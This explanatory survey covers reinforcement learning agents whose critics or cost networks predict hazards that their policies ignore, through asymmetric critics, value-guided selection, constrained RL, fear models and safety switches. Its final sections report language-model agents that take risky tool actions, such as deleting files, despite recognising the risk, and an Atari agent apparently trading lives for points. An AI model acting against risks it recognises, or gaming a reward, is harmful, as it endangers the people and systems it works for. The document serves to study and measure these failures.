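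Giving the critic extra information also has a drawback in this analysis, because the actor has to fit advantages that depend on information it doesn't have. In the example with the hidden saw, the best single estimate for stepping aside is −0.05, but the true advantages are 0.9 and −0.1, which leaves a typical error of about 0.22. An ordinary critic with an exact value function would give an advantage of −0.05 in both cases and leave no such error. The results of the analysis are upper limits for linear value functions and a fixed form of memory, so they don't guarantee that extra information helps a particular neural network.

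Giving the critic extra information also doesn't remove the difficulty of learning to act without it. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* proves that, under standard computational hardness assumptions, the basic asymmetric method can need a superpolynomial amount of experience, even for a class of problems in which observations carry information about the true state.

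Asymmetric critics mostly help in practice. Ebi and colleagues compared them with ordinary critics on 12 tasks, with 20 runs each. In a pole-balancing task that hid part of the state, the ordinary agent failed to converge within 2 million steps, and both asymmetric versions did clearly better. But the ordinary agent did best in a memory task called Repeat First.

The same study also used artificial environments to test which information is useful to the critic. In one, the agent observed two of five features, while the reward depended almost entirely on two others. Adding those two to the critic's input raised the total return over training from about 106,000 to 123,000. Giving the critic all five features produced 119,000. The standard deviations were between 16,000 and 18,000 over ten runs, so the difference between 123,000 and 119,000 could easily be chance.

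Theory covers only some of these methods. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), which gives extra information to an agent's learned model of its environment, notes that this use still lacks a detailed theoretical justification.

A critic with extra information usually works only in the simulator, because the real environment doesn't supply that information. Engineers who replay training episodes may find many points where V falls sharply and the policy doesn't respond. They need to check whether the policy's own observations contained any sign of the hazard before they look for a fault in the policy.

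## When a value function knows more than the policy uses

If a policy ignores a hazard that its value network detects, the agent should do better when the value predictions help choose its actions. An experimenter can test this by keeping both networks fixed and changing only how the agent picks actions. The test measures how much reward the policy fails to collect, but doesn't explain why the two networks differ. A higher return alone doesn't prove that the policy ignored the hazard, because the new procedure may also search through more possibilities.

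### Choosing actions with Q or V

With an action-value function, the program can take the action with the highest Q-value. If there are too many actions to list, as with a robot's continuous joint movements, it can sample N candidates from the policy and execute the one with the highest Q-value, a method called best-of-N selection. This can be fast compared with the movement itself. In *Mulligan* (2026), a robot threading a nut took a median of 39 milliseconds to generate and rank 16 candidate movements, including about 4 milliseconds for the critic's scoring, and each movement lasted 400 milliseconds.

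Best-of-N can only select from actions sampled from the policy. If the corridor agent dodges once in a hundred times, 16 samples contain no dodge 85 per cent of the time, so even a perfect critic would raise the rate of dodging only from 1 to 15 per cent. If the same critic scored both actions directly, the agent would dodge every time.

A PPO agent has only V, so the experimenter has to add a simulator or a learned model of the environment and compare r + γV(s') across the possible next states. A learned model adds errors. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) examines planners that compare a predicted image with an image of the goal. In one case, the comparison ranked a success above a failure 94 per cent of the time when it used the image that the simulator actually reached, but only 54 per cent of the time, close to chance, when it used the model's prediction of that image.

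Both Q and V predict the return of an agent that follows its usual policy after the next action. Suppose the agent can avoid the saw only by dodging twice in a row, and the policy makes each dodge with probability 0.01. The first dodge then has an action value of −0.99, compared with −1 for staying put. An exact critic would still rank the two actions correctly, but a small error could easily reverse the ranking.

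### Extracting a policy from a fixed value function

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recorded data without trying any actions itself. Many methods first train a value function and then train a policy from it, a step called policy extraction. Researchers usually blamed poor results on the value function. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested this by extracting policies from the same value function in three ways:

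- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded actions, giving each one the weight e^(α(Q−V)).
- DDPG+BC changes the policy's actions in whatever direction raises Q, with a penalty for straying from the data.
- SfBC trains a policy to imitate the data, then applies best-of-N selection to its actions.

Park and colleagues tested two ways of learning the value function in each of eight environments, including simulated walking, mazes and robot arms. They varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy separately, which took 15,488 training runs. DDPG+BC roughly matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings. In one walking task, the average scores were 99 for AWR, 140 for SfBC and 191 for DDPG+BC. But the value function was not always good enough. In a maze task with one of the value-learning methods, all three scored zero.

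The corridor shows how AWR can extract a poor policy from an exact value function. Suppose the recorded agent dodged once in a hundred times, so that the advantages are 0.99 for dodging and −0.01 for staying. With α = 1, each dodge has a weight of 2.69 and each crash a weight of 0.99. The extracted policy dodges only 2.7 per cent of the time, because AWR gives every recorded action a positive weight, so the policy still imitates the crashes. With α = 10, the policy dodges 99.6 per cent of the time, but each dodge counts about 22,000 times as much as a crash, so a few recorded actions determine the policy. Park and colleagues found severe overfitting in a maze task even at α = 3 when data were scarce.

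They also ran a version of the test with fixed networks. Their method, OPEX, takes the action a that the trained policy proposes and adjusts it before the agent executes it:

a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s,a)

The gradient ∇ₐQ is the direction in which a small change to the action raises Q fastest, and β sets the size of the change. Adjusting the action this way takes one extra line of code and no further training. The method improved on the unadjusted policy in many of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin, and often beat best-of-N selection. β ranged from 0.0003 to 1 across environments, so the method needs tuning.

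The adjustment may help partly because policies are inaccurate in unfamiliar situations. Park and colleagues let offline agents continue training in the environment and compared their actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the agents' actions became more accurate in the states they visited but not in the recorded ones. An agent may therefore have learned to avoid a hazard in the recorded situations but fail to avoid it in a slightly different one, even though the value function still ranks the actions correctly there. The study didn't test responses to hazards, and it covered only continuous actions. It also used action-value functions trained before the policy, unlike a PPO critic.

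### The value network left over from PPO

A language model trained with PPO is more like the agents in the earlier sections. Its actions are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its state is the prompt plus the text so far. Developers usually discard the value network after training. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept it and used it to choose tokens. This requires only V, not a separate model of the environment, because adding a token to the text gives the next state exactly.

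Their method uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations before choosing each token. Each round of the search starts from the current text and repeatedly follows the token with the highest

Q(s,a) + c·p(a|s)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s'))

until it reaches a text it has not yet evaluated. Here p(a|s) is the policy's probability for the token, N counts earlier visits, and the constant c controls how much the search favours probable tokens with few visits. The value network scores the new text, and the program uses the score to update Q for every token on the path. After 50 rounds, it picks a next token that the search visited often.

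In the main experiment, GPT-2 trained with PPO had to continue negative prompts with positive text. The table gives the percentage of continuations that were positive and their perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text.

| Method | Positive (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 52.44 | 3.57 |
| Best of 50 full texts, chosen by the value network | 51.47 | 3.56 |
| Best of several full texts, chosen by the reward model | 72.16 | 3.58 |
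| Value network ranks the next token, no tree | 62.47 | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.00 | 3.80 |
| Tree search with the value network | 86.72 | 3.42 |
| PPO policy after nine times as much further training | 86.34 | 4.12 |

Tree search with the value network raised the success rate by 34 points, but not all of that gain came from knowledge the policy had left unused. In another run, Liu and colleagues limited the search to one round and one candidate per token, so the program could only take the policy's most probable token and the value network had no influence. The success rate was still 64.06 per cent. Sampling less randomly is therefore enough to get about a third of the gain, although it made the continuations nearly identical. Increasing the rounds and candidates together from 1 to 50 gave the remaining 23 points.

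Replacing the value network with the reward model, which scores text during training, kept most of the gain. This suggests that the PPO value network added only about six points over the reward model. Because the reward model also contains information about sentiment, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

The reward model helped in choosing among complete texts, but the value network did not. Liu and colleagues note that PPO doesn't train the value network to match the final reward once a text is finished. A value network can therefore fail this test because the experimenter applied it to states it wasn't trained on.

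Further PPO training closed much of the gap. The policy alone reached 75.50 per cent after the shorter of two extended runs and 86.34 per cent after the longer one, while tree search reached 96.16 per cent after either run. The gain from tree search fell from 34 percentage points to 21 and then to 10, though part of this decline may be because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. This fits the worked example, where the critic becomes accurate well before the policy learns to act on the same information.

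Liu and colleagues also trained a model to avoid toxic text, the closest of their tasks to avoiding a hazard. Tree search lowered the average maximum toxicity per prompt from 0.188 to 0.124. This shows that the model could have produced less toxic text, but it doesn't show that V fell before the toxic words and the policy produced them anyway. In a chatbot task, ranking single tokens by value without a tree reduced the average reward from 1.72 to 0.89, so using a value network more directly can also make an agent worse.

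### Value guidance for robots

Recent work applies the same idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most of these models learn by imitating demonstrations and have no critic. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024), an early example, trained one value function on recorded data and used it to re-rank the actions of five robot policies. Performance improved consistently across 12 tasks.

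In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger value model on over 7,000 hours of recordings to predict how much longer a robot needs to finish its task. Re-ranking a fixed policy's actions with this model raised the success rate from 67.5 to 80.0 per cent. Both results show that the policies could produce better actions than they usually chose. But the value models were trained separately on other data, so the gains may come from information that the robot's own networks never learned.

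In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for that knowledge inside the policy by training linear probes to predict eventual success from the internal activations of fixed models. To make sure the probe was not only measuring elapsed time, they compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step. The main probe ranked 94 per cent of these pairs correctly.

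They then used the probe to help choose among 16 candidate movements from the robot model Pi0.5. In a plate-pushing task, Pi0.5 succeeded in 26.7 per cent of 300 trials with its default choice, 33.7 per cent with a random choice among the candidates, and 44.3 per cent when the probe guided the choice. The random choice is an important control because it accounts for 7 of the 17.6 percentage points gained. The probe also helped in a wine-rack task, where the success rate was 44.0 per cent with guided selection and 36.0 per cent with a random choice, but it made almost no difference in opening a drawer.

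Zhang and colleagues credit the probe with finding the better candidates, but their selector also used a simulator. It simulated the first five actions of every candidate, preferred any candidate that completed the task in those steps, and otherwise added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. Repeating the run with the probe scores shuffled and the simulator unchanged would show how much the probe contributed. Probes of general-purpose image models were nearly as accurate as probes of Pi0.5, so much of the information they use may simply describe the scene.

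Guidance can also change an action while the policy is still generating it. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a critic trained on the policy's own attempts, more like an actor-critic agent's critic. A small extra network learns which changes to an unfinished movement would raise the critic's final prediction, and the training objective penalizes large departures from what the policy would have done. This improved every policy tested without changing its weights. The critic therefore contained information that these policies did not use, although nothing in their imitation training had encouraged them to use it.

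### Choosing the critic's mistakes

Selecting the action with the highest predicted value favors actions whose value the critic overestimates. Suppose 16 candidates are equally good, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest prediction will on average be 0.88 above the true value, so the critic predicts a large improvement where none exists. The expected maximum of N standard normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log N) (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026), so this overestimate grows with the number of candidates.

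The agent loses reward when the critic's errors make a bad action look best. Suppose the corridor agent can also speed up, for a return of −3, but almost never did so in training. If the critic correctly values dodging at 0 but its error on speeding up has a standard deviation of 3, it will rank speeding up first about 16 per cent of the time. A fixed critic repeats the mistake whenever the situation recurs, so scoring the action again doesn't help. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) shows that if two actions differ in value by no more than twice the critic's maximum bias, the critic can rank them in the wrong order however much data the agent collects.

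The problem is worse when the same maximum enters training. Q-learning trains each prediction towards r + γ max Q(s',a'). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with recorded data the maximum may fall on an action nobody took. If the network overestimates that action's value, nothing in the data corrects the error, which then spreads to the predictions for earlier states.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) measured the effect in simulated robot tasks, with scorers trained on comparisons taking the place of critics. In a drawer task, a single noisy action earned 755, and a perfect scorer choosing among noisy actions earned 898. A scorer trained on 500 comparisons earned only 530 when it chose among 16 candidates. In a second task it earned 375, while a single action earned 878. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single action for every number of candidates tested.

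Testing a scorer on held-out comparisons can miss this weakness. A scorer that used camera images ranked held-out pairs correctly 87 per cent of the time, almost the same as one that used the simulator's state. But when a planner searched hard for actions that the image-based scorer rated highly, the robot opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs. The search finds unusual actions that the scorer rates wrongly, and a random test set contains few of these.

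One safeguard is to choose only among actions proposed by a policy trained on the data. *Value Flows* (2025) points out that this implicitly keeps the agent close to that data. *GEM* (2026) adds a separate score for how well the data support each candidate, and lowers the predicted value where several critics disagree. Its experiments suggest that both are necessary, because critics can disagree even about common actions. However, these safeguards make the test of unused knowledge less sensitive, because they exclude rare evasive actions.

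### Unused knowledge or extra search

A rise in predicted value is no evidence of a real gain, so the experimenter has to measure the return the agent receives. Where trials are impossible, the evaluation needs a model separate from the one used to choose actions. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses a critic to choose among proposed treatments and keeps that critic separate from every model that later estimates the outcomes. Otherwise the evaluation could repeat the errors that made a treatment look good.

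The experimenter can then check whether the candidates included a better action. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) does this by running different candidates from the same state to the end, and it separately tests whether a scoring rule picks out the successful ones. In one set of 20 planning failures in *Search or Scoring?*, choosing a better candidate could have prevented at most 3. In the other 17, the scorer ranked a known solution above every candidate, so it would have chosen correctly if the search had found that solution. A failure to improve therefore doesn't show that the value function lacks the relevant information.

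A success can be equally misleading when the test uses a simulator. If the saw is one step away, simulating both actions gives a reward of −1 for staying and 0 for dodging. The agent would dodge even if the value network predicted zero everywhere, because the simulator supplies all the information. Repeating the test with a constant in place of V would show this, since the agent would still dodge. If the collision is 20 steps away, a one-step simulation gives the same reward for both actions, so only the value predictions can differ between them. If the return rises in that case, and the gain disappears when a constant replaces V, that is good evidence that the value network had information the policy did not use.

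## Agents with a separate cost critic: when predicted harm carries no weight

If a collision doesn't reduce later reward, training on reward doesn't teach a value network to predict it. Some designers therefore add a cost critic, a second value network that predicts future harm. Its predictions affect behaviour only through a weight that changes during training. If that weight falls to zero, the policy can fail to avoid an injury even when the critic correctly predicts that it is almost certain.

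### The multiplier

Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, J_r, among those whose expected harm, J_c, stays within a budget d. The environment reports a cost at each step, often 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other, and J_c is the expected total. The most common method puts a price on harm and maximizes

J_r − ν(J_c − d)

The multiplier ν is the amount of reward that one unit of harm cancels. The program improves the policy while holding ν fixed, then adjusts ν with a step size α:

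ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_c − d))

The multiplier rises when average harm exceeds the budget, and otherwise falls towards zero.

The policy trains on a combined advantage:

A = A_r − νA_c

Here A_r comes from the reward critic and A_c from the cost critic. A_c measures how much more harm an action leads to than the policy's average in that state. The budget is a constant, so it doesn't affect the policy's gradient.

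Suppose a saw is in view, and staying on the path gains 2 more reward than dodging but causes 10 more units of harm. With a multiplier of ν on harm, staying is better by 2 − 10ν, so dodging is better only when ν exceeds 0.2. If the agent dodges with probability p, the expected gradient on the dodge logit is (10ν − 2)·p(1−p). At ν = 0.3, this is p(1−p), the same as in the original worked example. The gradient is close to zero when p is, so an agent that almost never dodges will learn slowly even after ν exceeds 0.2.

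### Harm within the budget

Suppose the budget is 25 units per episode and the saw appears in one episode out of ten. An agent that always stays on the path suffers 10 units of harm when the saw appears, so it averages 1 unit per episode. With α = 0.01, each update lowers ν by 0.24, so a multiplier of 0.2 falls to zero in one step. The policy update then multiplies the cost critic's prediction by zero, even if the critic correctly predicts 10 units of harm every time the saw appears. The combined advantage is just A_r, which favours staying.

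Not dodging the hazard is the best policy for the stated objective, because dodging would lower the reward and the agent is already within its budget. If there is a fault, it is that the budget averages harm over whole episodes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can break a safety rule at individual steps while its total harm stays below the limit.

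A tighter budget doesn't necessarily prevent the collisions. With d = 0.5, the best policy within the budget dodges half the time, but this policy is optimal only when the multiplier ν is exactly 0.2, which makes the two actions equally good. In practice, ν may rise above 0.2. The agent then dodges every time, harm falls below the budget, ν drops below 0.2, and the agent goes back to staying. Zhang and colleagues attribute such oscillations to the multiplier lagging behind changes in the policy.

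A single multiplier also gives harm the same weight in every state. At ν = 0.1, the agent would give up 0.5 reward to avoid 10 units of harm in one place, but it would not give up the 2 reward needed to avoid the saw. According to Zhang and colleagues, such agents usually end up too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in hazardous ones.

### Safety Gym

The historical benchmark for these agents is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box. The hazards include forbidden areas on the floor, fragile vases and moving objects, and their layout changes every episode. Each unsafe step gives the agent a cost of 1, which is recorded separately from the reward.

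In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested five algorithms on 18 of these environments, with three runs in each. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the budget was 25. TRPO is an earlier relative of PPO, and CPO tries to satisfy the budget at every update by recalculating the penalty. The table gives averages relative to unconstrained PPO.

| Algorithm | Reward | Harm above the budget | Harm per step over all of training |
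|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The multiplier removed nearly all the harm above the budget, so the cost critic's predictions clearly affected these policies on average. The policies also lost two-thirds or more of their reward. With a four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier earned essentially no reward, although PPO without one learned to walk.

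A score of zero in the third column still allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, and the average can hide much worse episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the spread in its training data for a wheeled robot in a goal task. TRPO with a multiplier had an average cost of 16.65, but about one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more. TRPO without a constraint averaged 19.88. Even that agent would meet a budget of 25, so the multiplier would fall to zero and the cost critic would have no influence. The paper's method reduced the average cost to 0.22 and the task reward by about 5 per cent.

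### Violations in recent agents

Agents still exceed these budgets. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a limit of 25 on goal and button tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the benchmark's successor. Two existing algorithms, PCPO and IPO, earned more reward than the paper's method but found no policy within the limit. The new method kept to the limit better than the algorithms it was compared with, but at the chosen setting it also broke the limit frequently, in return for much more reward.

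The benchmark measures these violations as total cost above a budget. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety Gymnasium is designed around expected cumulative costs. An agent that ignores a predicted hazard but stays under its budget would count as a success. Totals also can't show whether the cost critic predicted a particular collision.

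Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a positive budget makes no sense when any violation would be a catastrophe. With a budget of zero, the multiplier can never fall, because J_c is never negative. Averaging could then no longer bring the saw's harm within budget, but the penalty might become so large that the agent stops attempting the task. Wagner and colleagues write that existing agents tend to be unsafe when the penalty is small and too cautious when it is large.

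They also show how a strict limit can stop an agent from learning a safe action. In their example, the agent has to enter a second state to earn a reward, and one of the two actions there is dangerous. CPO reduces harm as fast as possible, so it never makes entering more likely, even though the other action is safe. In the corridor, such an agent might learn to stay out instead of dodging. SB-TRPO requires each update to make only a fixed fraction of the largest possible reduction in harm. In problems with finitely many states and actions, its idealized version provably reaches zero harm, where that is possible, and earns the highest reward available without harm.

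Another remedy replaces the single multiplier with a network that outputs a separate ν(s) for each state. The weight on predicted harm could then exceed 0.2 beside the saw and stay near zero elsewhere. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a motion planner for self-driving cars, the ideal multiplier is zero in a safe state, finite on the boundary and infinite where the constraint can't be satisfied.

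Zhang and colleagues explain that a multiplier network can spread a high penalty to safe states near a hazard, and can lose a penalty that is still needed when the policy changes. Their method adds a penalty on the square of the predicted harm, which takes effect immediately, and trains the network by regression towards a calculated target. They report more reward and better safety than existing methods. Their convergence proof assumes exact function approximation and a convex problem, conditions that neural-network policies generally don't meet.

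A separate multiplier for each state isn't always necessary. *EigenSafe* (2025) used a single multiplier, which grew large enough to enforce the constraints, even though the paper's theory called for one that varies with state and action.

### Learned danger penalties

A designer can also give predicted danger a fixed weight, which doesn't shrink when average harm is low. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, did this for Q-learning agents. They trained a separate "fear model" to estimate F(s), the probability that state s leads to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The program then subtracts the estimate from the Q-learning target:

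r + γ max Q(s',a') − wF(s')

The weight w sets how much danger counts. Because the penalty changes the action values, the danger signal directly affects the agent's choices.

The method was meant to stop agents from forgetting hazards they had learned to avoid. An agent that avoids a hazard stops collecting examples of it. Old examples eventually drop out of the stored data, or become a tiny share of it, and further training can raise the predicted value of the dangerous actions again. The agent then returns to the hazard and has to relearn to avoid it. A large negative reward doesn't prevent this, because it disappears from the data along with those examples.

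Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game in which an agent moves left or right on a hill. The agent earns more reward higher up but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary Q-learning agent quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it began always moving right. The fear model avoids this by storing dangerous and safe states separately and drawing half of every training batch from each. Agents with the fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes more often to an ordinary agent didn't help.

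In this kind of forgetting, the value network itself stops predicting the danger, which isn't quite the same as a policy ignoring a hazard that the network detects. PPO might be at least as vulnerable, since it discards its data after each update. Ray and colleagues note that standard agents without stored experience must keep having unsafe events to learn about them.

The timing of the warning also matters. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Lipton and colleagues first labelled only the last five steps before a failure as dangerous. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model accurately gave a warning in exactly those five steps, but by then it was too late to save the pole. The researchers therefore extended the warning period to 20 steps.

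A longer warning period also labels more harmless states as dangerous. If the penalty weight w is 10 and the fear model gives a harmless shadow in the corridor a danger of 0.3, the penalty is 3. An agent that would gain 2 by walking on then steps aside unnecessarily. Lipton and colleagues prove that with an accurate fear model and rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward per step falls by at most wε, where ε is the largest share of time that the best policy spends in danger states. If ε is 0.02, this limit is 0.01 at the weight of 0.5 used in their Atari games, but 0.8 at the weight of 40 used on the hill, which is a weak guarantee.

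A fixed penalty also doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. In Asteroids, the fear model increased the score and reduced the number of lives lost. In Seaquest, it increased the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent found a strategy that trades lives for points.

### Handing control to a safety policy

A penalty can influence behaviour only by changing what the agent learns, whereas a switch can act on a prediction immediately, even if the main policy gives that prediction no weight. In the corridor, a program could switch to a trained dodging policy whenever the predicted harm exceeds 5. The agent would then avoid the saw even with ν = 0, but would lose 2 reward each time.

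*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) describes such a system for a cart with a pole and for a simulated drone. A safety policy was first trained in simulation, along with critics that estimate how many steps it needs to return to a safe region. A second policy then learned to reach goals. For the cart, the safety policy takes over when the estimated number of steps, averaged over the worst 10 per cent of predicted outcomes, exceeds 70. The goal policy regains control when the estimate for its own proposed action falls below 30. Another critic can also trigger the switch to the safety policy if the system is too close to failure.

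Over 500,000 steps of training, the cart made at most 27 mistakes in any run, and some runs had none. A standard agent without the switch made far more mistakes but reached about 98 per cent of its goals, compared with about 70 per cent for the agent with the switch. Some goals lay close to the ends of the track, and the safety policy kept the cart away from those areas. The drone made at most 7 mistakes and reached almost as many goals as the standard agent, though its results varied more.

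The thresholds determine how much exploration the agent gives up. With both set to 30 steps, the agent made no mistakes on the cart in any run but reached very few goals. Raising both to 70 let it reach more goals, but it also made many more mistakes.

Every mistake in the cart's 70/30 setting happened while the safety policy was in control. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues conclude that the switch had detected the danger but acted too late. In the failed episode they illustrate, the critics disagreed strongly before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states. The goal policy had led the cart into states that the safety policy rarely reached on its own. The number of mistakes also depended heavily on the quality of the safety policy. One pretrained version had none in three runs, while the worst had more than 25. The agent responded to the predicted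 danger but failed to avoid it, which is different from a policy ignoring a hazard.

Safety doesn't always reduce reward this much. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested safety filters, which restrict an agent to actions classified as safe, on Safety Gymnasium. The filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, and the agents matched or exceeded the performance of standard constrained methods. The filter must be permissive enough to allow the harmless actions the agent needs for its task.

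## Language-model agents that state a risk and act against it

Most language-model agents have no value network to read when they act, because developers usually discard it after PPO training or use GRPO, which has none. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, give the advantage that GRPO uses instead. The program samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

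Â = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Researchers therefore measure what such an agent "knows" by reading the reasoning it writes before acting, asking it questions, or training probes on its internal activations instead. None of these measures predicts a return. A model that writes "a saw is coming" has described the hazard, but not how much reward it expects to lose. The results in this section are therefore only analogous to a falling value prediction.

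The mismatch is usually called the knowing-doing gap. It occurs when a model has the relevant knowledge, or can describe the consequences of its behaviour, but doesn't act accordingly.

### Correct calculations and greedy choices

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 model on a bandit task. The agent has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from several buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the agent doesn't know.

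The prompt instructed the model to write out the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, calculate its scores and act on them. A button's UCB score is its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks with each press. An untried button has an infinite score, so UCB presses every button once before repeating any.

The researchers ran 64 games and counted a rationale as correct if it ranked the right button highest. They put the share of correct rationales at 87 per cent in the main text and 89 per cent in the appendix. The conference version, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), breaks down all the steps as follows, in per cent:

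| Rationale | Greedy choice | UCB's choice | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Incorrect | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When its rationale was correct, the model made the greedy choice 64 per cent of the time and the UCB choice only 24 per cent of the time.

Here "greedy" means the button with the highest score among those already tried. If UCB's choice had already been tried, it would also be the greedy choice, and the step would count as UCB's choice. All the greedy choices in the first row must therefore come from steps where the correct calculation favoured an untried button. An agent that stops exploring early repeats this mistake at every later step, so the 58.1 per cent may reflect one persistent habit. In ordinary games with ten buttons, the model tried about 65 per cent of the buttons and tried few new ones after the tenth press.

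It is less clear how much this habit hurts performance. With 20 buttons, the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter models lost less reward than UCB did, because UCB must use 20 of its 50 presses to try each button once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this result to the short games. A model that departs from UCB has therefore failed to follow its own calculation, but it hasn't necessarily earned less.

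The researchers then fine-tuned the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models on their own reasoning, using PPO's clipped objective. Both models lost less reward afterwards, and the smaller one tried 12 per cent more of the buttons. Adding a reward of 1 for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50 to 70 per cent. This fits the worked example, where the policy learned slowly because it rarely tried the better action.

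When the 27-billion-parameter model had to try every button first, it performed almost as well as UCB, so it chose well once it had data on all the buttons. The 2025 paper says fine-tuning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but its results for the fine-tuned models cover reward and exploration, and it doesn't repeat the UCB test on them.

### A reference policy with the same information

The bandit test works because the researchers can calculate UCB's choice exactly. In most tasks, an agent that does badly may have missed a problem, or it may have noticed the problem and responded badly. Comparing the agent with a policy that sees the hidden state doesn't separate these two causes, because the agent lacks that information. An asymmetric critic can make a sensible policy look faulty for the same reason.

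In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), an agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, affect its costs and produce noisy symptoms. Each week, the agent must submit a written rationale with its order. The study also uses a reference policy that receives only the agent's observations. Every policy faces the same shocks, because a random seed fixes them in advance and the orders can't change them.

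The reference policy uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition. It then samples about 200 possible futures, estimates the cost of a few candidate actions in each, and takes the cheapest. A second policy provides a floor by restocking to a fixed level every week and ignoring the symptoms. With C for total cost, the score is

skill = (C_floor − C_agent) / (C_floor − C_reference)

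In one episode, the floor policy cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the floor policy, the reference policy saved $2,169 by using the symptoms and Claude saved $562, which gives Claude a skill of 562/2,169, or 0.26.

The table shows results for four models over 50 seeds. A stockout means demand exceeded the available stock, and a week counts as diagnosed if the rationale named a condition that was really causing trouble.

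| Model | Problems named | Average skill | Stockouts, diagnosed weeks | Stockouts, undiagnosed weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models named nearly the same share of problems, typically within a week of the start, but their costs differed widely. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse on average than a rule that ignored every symptom.

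In the episode above, Claude Sonnet 5 recognized that the port was congested but counted 104 units in transit as usable stock, including goods stuck behind the congestion. It stopped ordering by sea and ended with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure but overreacted to it. It paid for air freight and ordered 80 units when weekly demand was about 20, and finished with a skill of −1.45. Measuring only whether an agent responds to a hazard would miss this overreaction.

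All four models had more stockouts in diagnosed weeks than in undiagnosed ones. Deb and Krishnan explain that the most severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand. The stockout rate therefore can't measure how often an agent ignored its own diagnosis.

The reference policy has an advantage over the agents because it uses the true probabilities of each condition starting and ending, while the agents get only a verbal description. An agent may name the congestion correctly but misjudge how long it will last, and the grader checked only the name. Some of the lost skill may therefore come from missing knowledge. Each model also played each seed only once, so the scores for single episodes are uncertain.

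### Answers to direct questions

Researchers can measure a model's knowledge more directly by asking it whether an action is dangerous. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built three tests from the same 328 recorded runs, in which agents had taken risky actions with simulated software tools. They tested nine models released between 2023 and early 2025.

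In the knowledge test, the agent reads a general description of a situation and an action, such as deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they matter, and says whether the action is risky. In the identification test, it answers the same question about the full record of the run. In the execution test, it takes over just before the risky action and decides what to do next.

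Pass rates were above 98 per cent for knowledge, between 60.3 and 88.4 per cent for identification (average 78.2), and between 4.8 and 25.6 per cent for execution (average 13.3). More capable models did not have a smaller gap between identification and execution.

The three pass rates are not strictly comparable. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would pass the first two tests in every case. To pass the execution test, a model needed the top score from another language model that rated safety from 0 to 3. The cases also came from runs in which agents had already acted dangerously, which makes low execution scores more likely. The fall from 78.2 to 13.3 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often a model acts against a risk that it would otherwise have recognized.

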